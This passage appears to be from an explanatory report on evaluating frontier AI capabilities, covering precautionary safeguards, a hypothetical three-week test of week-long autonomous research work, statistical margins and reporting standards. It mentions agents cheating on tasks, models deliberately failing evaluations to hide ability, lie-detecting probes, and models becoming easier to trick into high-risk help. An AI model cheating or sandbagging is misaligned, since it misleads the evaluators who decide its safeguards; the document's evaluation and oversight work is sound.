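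The researchers had access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This was because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

This kind of study can inform a decision when no test suite can. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on the study, that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. But the evidence is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report and that METR's access depends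 on company policy. The study also relied partly on an index of benchmark scores, so the weaknesses of benchmarks affect it too.

Other evidence from inside companies makes models look less capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam put the real time horizons at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations were 33 to 41 times higher.

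Naam's figures and METR's study can both be right. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with their research and seldom does it alone. A model can therefore speed up a team considerably even if it can't finish long, messy projects by itself. Which result matters depends on whether the threat is a person helped by a model or a model acting alone.

Data on real use are a poor basis for ruling out a capability, because employees may give up on a model after a few attempts, while an attacker might spend weeks eliciting it. The data also come too late for risks that begin when staff first use the model. In the insider case there may be no relevant data, because the work of Anthropic's programmers does not include wiping servers at waterworks.

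### When should a company assume the capability is present?

The remaining option is to add safeguards without proof that the model needs them. OpenAI has done this several times. Its safety policy calls for safeguards at two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

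Later classifications have been firmer. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly at the High level for AI self-improvement. These classifications concern newer models, so they do not prove that the earlier precautions were necessary.

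Using safeguards without testing first is better when danger is likely, testing is slow or safeguards are cheap. Given the strong test's three-week delay, the company should skip the test if it thinks the chance of danger is above about 35%. If it can reuse safeguards from its last model, cutting their cost from $8 million to $2 million, and puts the chance of danger at 10%, the strong test is worth only $1.13 million, less than the $3.11 million it costs in money and delay.

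The main drawback is that safeguards also restrict safe models. If 10% of models are dangerous and the company applies safeguards to all of them, then on average 7.2 of the 8 units it spends per model go to models that did not need safeguards. For example, a biologist might be unable to get help with a vaccine, or a security team might be unable to test its own network.

A company can often avoid both the delay and most of the needless restriction by releasing with safeguards, running the strong test afterwards, and then keeping or removing the safeguards depending on the result. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers run detailed assessments alongside a limited release. If the cost of safeguards is spread evenly over a year, three weeks of them cost $0.46 million. The net value is about $5.4 million, compared with $2.91 million if the company delays the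 release for the test. This approach requires that the safeguards work from the first day and that the company can still restrict the release later, which it can't do if it publishes the weights.

Taking precautions also means that a developer has to show that its safeguards work, rather than what the model can do. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into helping with high-risk requests, and it had to adjust when they refuse such requests. If safeguards may fail, the company still needs to know how much damage the model could do without them.

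A company that stops testing cannot tell whether a model treated as High is just above the threshold or close to Critical, so it does not know whether it needs stronger safeguards. It also has no measured result to compare with its next model, and has to begin that model's assessment with a slower and more expensive test.

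## What would a full design look like for a team with three weeks?

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires four outside testers for 15 working days to find out whether its new model can complete research-engineering projects of about a week without help. The testers have $30,000 for running the model, including rented graphics processors. They can query a version that does not refuse requests, and they can read its reasoning. METR had similar access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and also had a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold.

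### The decision and the ideal test

The developer plans to give the model to all its research staff. If the model can finish at least half of week-long projects (each about 40 hours of work for a skilled person), the developer will first add monitoring and tighten security. It chose one half because it thinks that at lower rates, staff would spend too long checking and redoing the model's work. The original plan will go ahead only if the evaluation rules out this ability. If the model clearly has the ability, the new controls will be permanent. If the result is unclear, the developer has agreed in writing to add them temporarily.

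In an ideal test, the team would draw 100 unpublished week-long projects at random from the work of research engineers. A matched expert and the agent would each do every project, the agent's budget would match the expert's pay, and graders would not know who had done the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study in which METR priced expert work at $150 an hour. At that rate, each project would cost $6,000 for the expert and up to $6,000 for the agent, so the test would cost up to $1.2 million before grading. Its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

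The testers have 2.5% of that money, so they relax the design one item at a time:

| Ideal | What the team does | Assumption | How able the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 week-long projects | 30 tasks of 8 to 16 hours that the team already owns, and three week-long projects | A model that fails most of the shorter tasks would fail most week-long ones | Too able |
| Messy goals that the project's owner judges | Clear instructions and automatic scoring on the 30 tasks | The owner would accept what the scorer accepts | Too able |
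| A matched expert on every project | The time that one person recorded on each project | That person is typical | Often not able enough, because the agent lacks the person's background knowledge |
| $6,000 for each attempt | $420 for each of the 30 tasks, $3,000 for each long project | More spending would add little | Not able enough |
| Every tool an engineer would use | A simple scaffold and a list of approved websites | The agent needs nothing else | Not able enough |
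| Graders who don't know whose work they read | Two testers who did not watch the run, with criteria fixed in advance | Knowing that an AI did the work does not sway them | Either |

The 30 tasks are shorter and clearer than the real job, and their scoring is easier to satisfy, so they are better for ruling out the ability than for showing that the model has it. METR has found that agents score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where Newsroom America notes that a program can check the answer. Only the three long projects give direct evidence of whether the model can do week-long work.

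The small budget and simple scaffold could hide an ability, so a rule-out result needs a safety margin.

### How the team divides its money and days

The team assumes an average price of $21 per million tokens, based on Claude Opus 4.1's list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, with nine input tokens for every output token. The team rents processors at $2.50 an hour, the rate *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives for a high-end H100.

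| Part | Working days | Person-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, elicitation and written decision rule | 1–3 | 12 | $2,100 |
| Screen: seven existing tasks of 8 hours | 4 | 4 | $1,575 |
| Main set: 30 tasks, up to 20 million tokens each | 5–13 | 19 | $13,500 |
| Three long projects | 5–13 | 15 | $10,080 |
| Report | 14–15 | 8 | None |
| Reserve | | 2 | $2,745 |
| Total | | 60 | $30,000 |

**Elicitation.** The $2,100 pays for 20 attempts of 5 million tokens each at separate practice tasks. One tester improves the scaffold, then a colleague tries to beat the result. If the colleague quickly succeeds, the scaffold is not ready.

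The screen uses RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems. A single pass costs $140 to $840 in processor time, and the team budgets $735 for tokens. RE-Bench includes results from 71 expert attempts, so the team doesn't have to pay for a human comparison. The problems have been public since 2024, so the model may have seen solutions, which would inflate its scores.

The team uses the screen's results to decide how many long projects to run. If the model matches the typical expert on no more than one problem, the team drops one long project and spends the $3,000 on elicitation. If the model does well on most of the problems, the team runs all three long projects. The team should expect to need all three for a leading model, since Faisal reports that such models can now finish some week-long tasks.

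Each attempt in the main set costs $420 in tokens and $30 for 12 hours on a processor. The team reports the success rate at 5 million and at 20 million tokens, using the same runs for both. It spends about 15 person-days reading transcripts and another four fixing bugs. The reserve covers six new attempts.

The team runs each task only once. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each mixed task, running 30 tasks once each gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. Running each task six times, as METR usually does, would reduce the standard error only to 7.8 points and cost six times as much.

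The two long projects each run for six days, with a budget of $3,000 for the agent and $360 for 144 hours on a processor. In the first, the agent has to reproduce the main result of an unpublished paper from its written method. In the second, it has to turn a research prototype into a data pipeline that other people can run. Someone outside the team has recently done each project and recorded that it took about 40 hours.

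The third project is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, so a 40-hour week corresponds to a 2.5% cut. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best, Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, so the team has to time several runs of the final version before accepting a result.

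The team allows one person-day to set up each project. Kapoor and colleagues needed about eight hours of work and $50 to set up the computer and accounts for their iPhone test. They made two dry runs before the main run and found bugs. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and when it could ask for help, because it might otherwise have avoided asking when it should. The team takes the same steps, and has a second model watch the runs and alert a person if the agent does something unexpected.

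### How large is the margin of error?

If the model completes 15 of the 30 main tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 31% to 69%. The estimate for the long projects is much less precise, since two successes in three attempts are compatible with a rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The team should not convert these results into a time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, even though METR used far more tasks.

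A wide interval can still settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the upper end, just under six hours, is far below a threshold of one 40-hour week.

### Conclusions written in advance

On day 3, before any scored run, the team sends the developer three conclusions and the results that would lead to each:

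| Conclusion | Result that leads to it | Text the team will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | No more than four of the 30 main tasks succeed, at most one of them after 5 million tokens. No long project meets its criteria. The reasoning shows no sign of deliberate failure. | "The model finishes fewer than half of week-long projects unaided. This assumes that better elicitation and a larger budget would raise its success rate by a factor of 1.6 at most. The conclusion expires in three months." |
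| Shown | At least 21 main tasks succeed and two long projects meet their criteria, or all three long projects do. Nobody did part of the agent's work. | "The model has finished week-long projects unaided. It probably finishes at least half of them, but three projects cannot establish the rate." |
| Undetermined | Any other result | "We could not tell whether the model finishes at least half of week-long projects. The main reason was [reason]. The next test should be [test]." |

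Four successes in 30 attempts give an upper limit of 31%, which multiplied by 1.6 is 49%, just below the threshold. A larger token budget could use up much of this margin. If one of the four successes came after 5 million tokens, extending the trend to about 140 million tokens, the amount $3,000 buys, would raise the rate from 13% to 18%, a factor of about 1.4. That would leave little margin for gains from a better scaffold, although the shorter, clearer tasks provide extra margin of unknown size.

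The rule for "shown" accepts weaker evidence because the developer would rather add unnecessary controls than miss a capable model. A model with a 70% success rate is about five times as likely as one with a 25% rate to succeed on at least two of three long projects.

The team can also calculate how often each rule would apply. A model that succeeds on 10% of tasks like those in the main set has an 82% chance of scoring four or fewer, while a model that succeeds on 20% has a 26% chance. A model with an 80% success rate has a 94% chance of scoring at least 21, compared with 59% for a model with a 70% rate. If the developer expects a success rate somewhere in the middle, it should know before paying that the test will probably not settle the question.

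A model that succeeds on half of the main tasks on average has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring four or fewer and being cleared by bad luck. If a capable model is wrongly cleared, a poor scaffold or deliberate failure is a much more likely cause.

The team also needs a rule for cheating, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. The team counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. If excluding those attempts would change the conclusion, the team reports the result as undetermined. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the team also lists the prohibited shortcuts in each task.

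### What changes if one constraint changes?

With only five days, the team would cut the long projects first, because each takes six days. Without them, it could conclude only "ruled out" or "undetermined", not "shown". It would also drop the screen, whose main purpose was to decide how many long projects to run. Of its 20 person-days, the team could spend six on setup and elicitation, two on bugs, four on the report and eight on transcripts, which allows about two hours per transcript.

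Money is no longer the tightest limit. The team could double the main budget to 40 million tokens for about $27,000, including processors. At 50 output tokens a second, each attempt would take about 22 hours. A team with less time should therefore run fewer kinds of test, but may be able to give each attempt more computing power.

With ten times the money, $300,000, the team would first raise the token budget. It could allow 200 million tokens on each main task, at a total cost of $126,000, and the runs would finish in about five days. The team could then measure much of the safety margin that it otherwise has to assume. It could also give each long project $10,000, METR's limit in the speedrun study, and pay outside experts to grade the results.

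The number of main tasks would change less, because new tasks take time to build and check, and the four testers have almost no days to spare. Hiring contractors would help, but the team would have to train them and check their work within the same three weeks.

With white-box access, the team could fine-tune the model on practice tasks and look for signs that it is hiding an ability. These checks would make a failure more credible evidence that the model lacks the ability. They would not change what a success on a long project means.

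Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's size, its access to the audited model and the number of queries it could use. They then compared the combinations that performed equally well to find how many extra queries would make up for less access.

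Whether deeper access to the model helped more than extra queries and a larger probe depended on the audit. More queries and a larger probe mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help when the lies were of a new kind.

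None of these audits measures capability, and a different kind of probe might do better with the same access. Still, they give the team some reason to ask for limited internal access for the week-long projects, to check for deception, before it asks for full access. The team should also set aside several days to build the probe, probably by dropping one long project.

### What should the report contain?

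*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for reporting evaluations, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting its minimum, and nothing otherwise. All the information has to be in one document, so that readers don't have to search for the paper behind each benchmark.

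McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks, but they say that many of its considerations also apply to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Most of it carries over to the week-long projects:

| STREAM group | What a report has to give | How it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample task with an answer | Directly, with faster AI research as the threat. The team can publish one task that it no longer uses. |
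| Construction and grading | Number and type of tasks, who wrote and checked the criteria, and how well graders agree | With changes. The team describes software environments instead of question formats. |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Directly. The team adds the scaffold and token limits. |
| Performance | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions | Directly. The other conditions include the 5-million-token budget and other ways to count cheating. |
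| Baselines | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none | Partly. Two projects have one person's recorded time, and the speedrun has only an estimate. |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review before release, and disagreements | Directly. The pre-written conclusions supply much of this. |

STREAM does not cover everything that matters for long agent runs, so the team should also publish its costs, every human intervention and as many transcripts as it safely can. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets an independent party check it and describe the result. The standard covers only reporting, so a bad test with a complete description can still score well.

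The report should say who paid for the test and what the developer could remove from the text. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol says that OpenAI had to approve the text, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR (2025) also lists a standard, AEF-1, for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

### How well do published reports meet these standards?

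*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

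Individual evaluations met fewer criteria than that combined count suggests. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

A report that gives scores for only one answer format can hide an improvement in ability. On a virology test, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

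The review covers only three reports, all older than STREAM, so it does not measure compliance with the standard. All three reviewers helped write STREAM. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so others were probably worse. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to compare results across reports. The system collects public results in a common format and traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset of tasks and scoring rule. It shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different sources agree. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary.

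The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and score, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators.

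For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. The system draws mainly on leaderboards, shared databases and automatic extraction, so it may miss a setting that a developer describes only in a long PDF. The figures still show how little a reader can learn from the public record without searching for each original report.

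For agent tests, the system also checks for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. The plan and limits were missing from every agent result. The four testers can fill in the plan from the decision rule they sent to the developer on day 3, and the limits from the budget they already have for each attempt.
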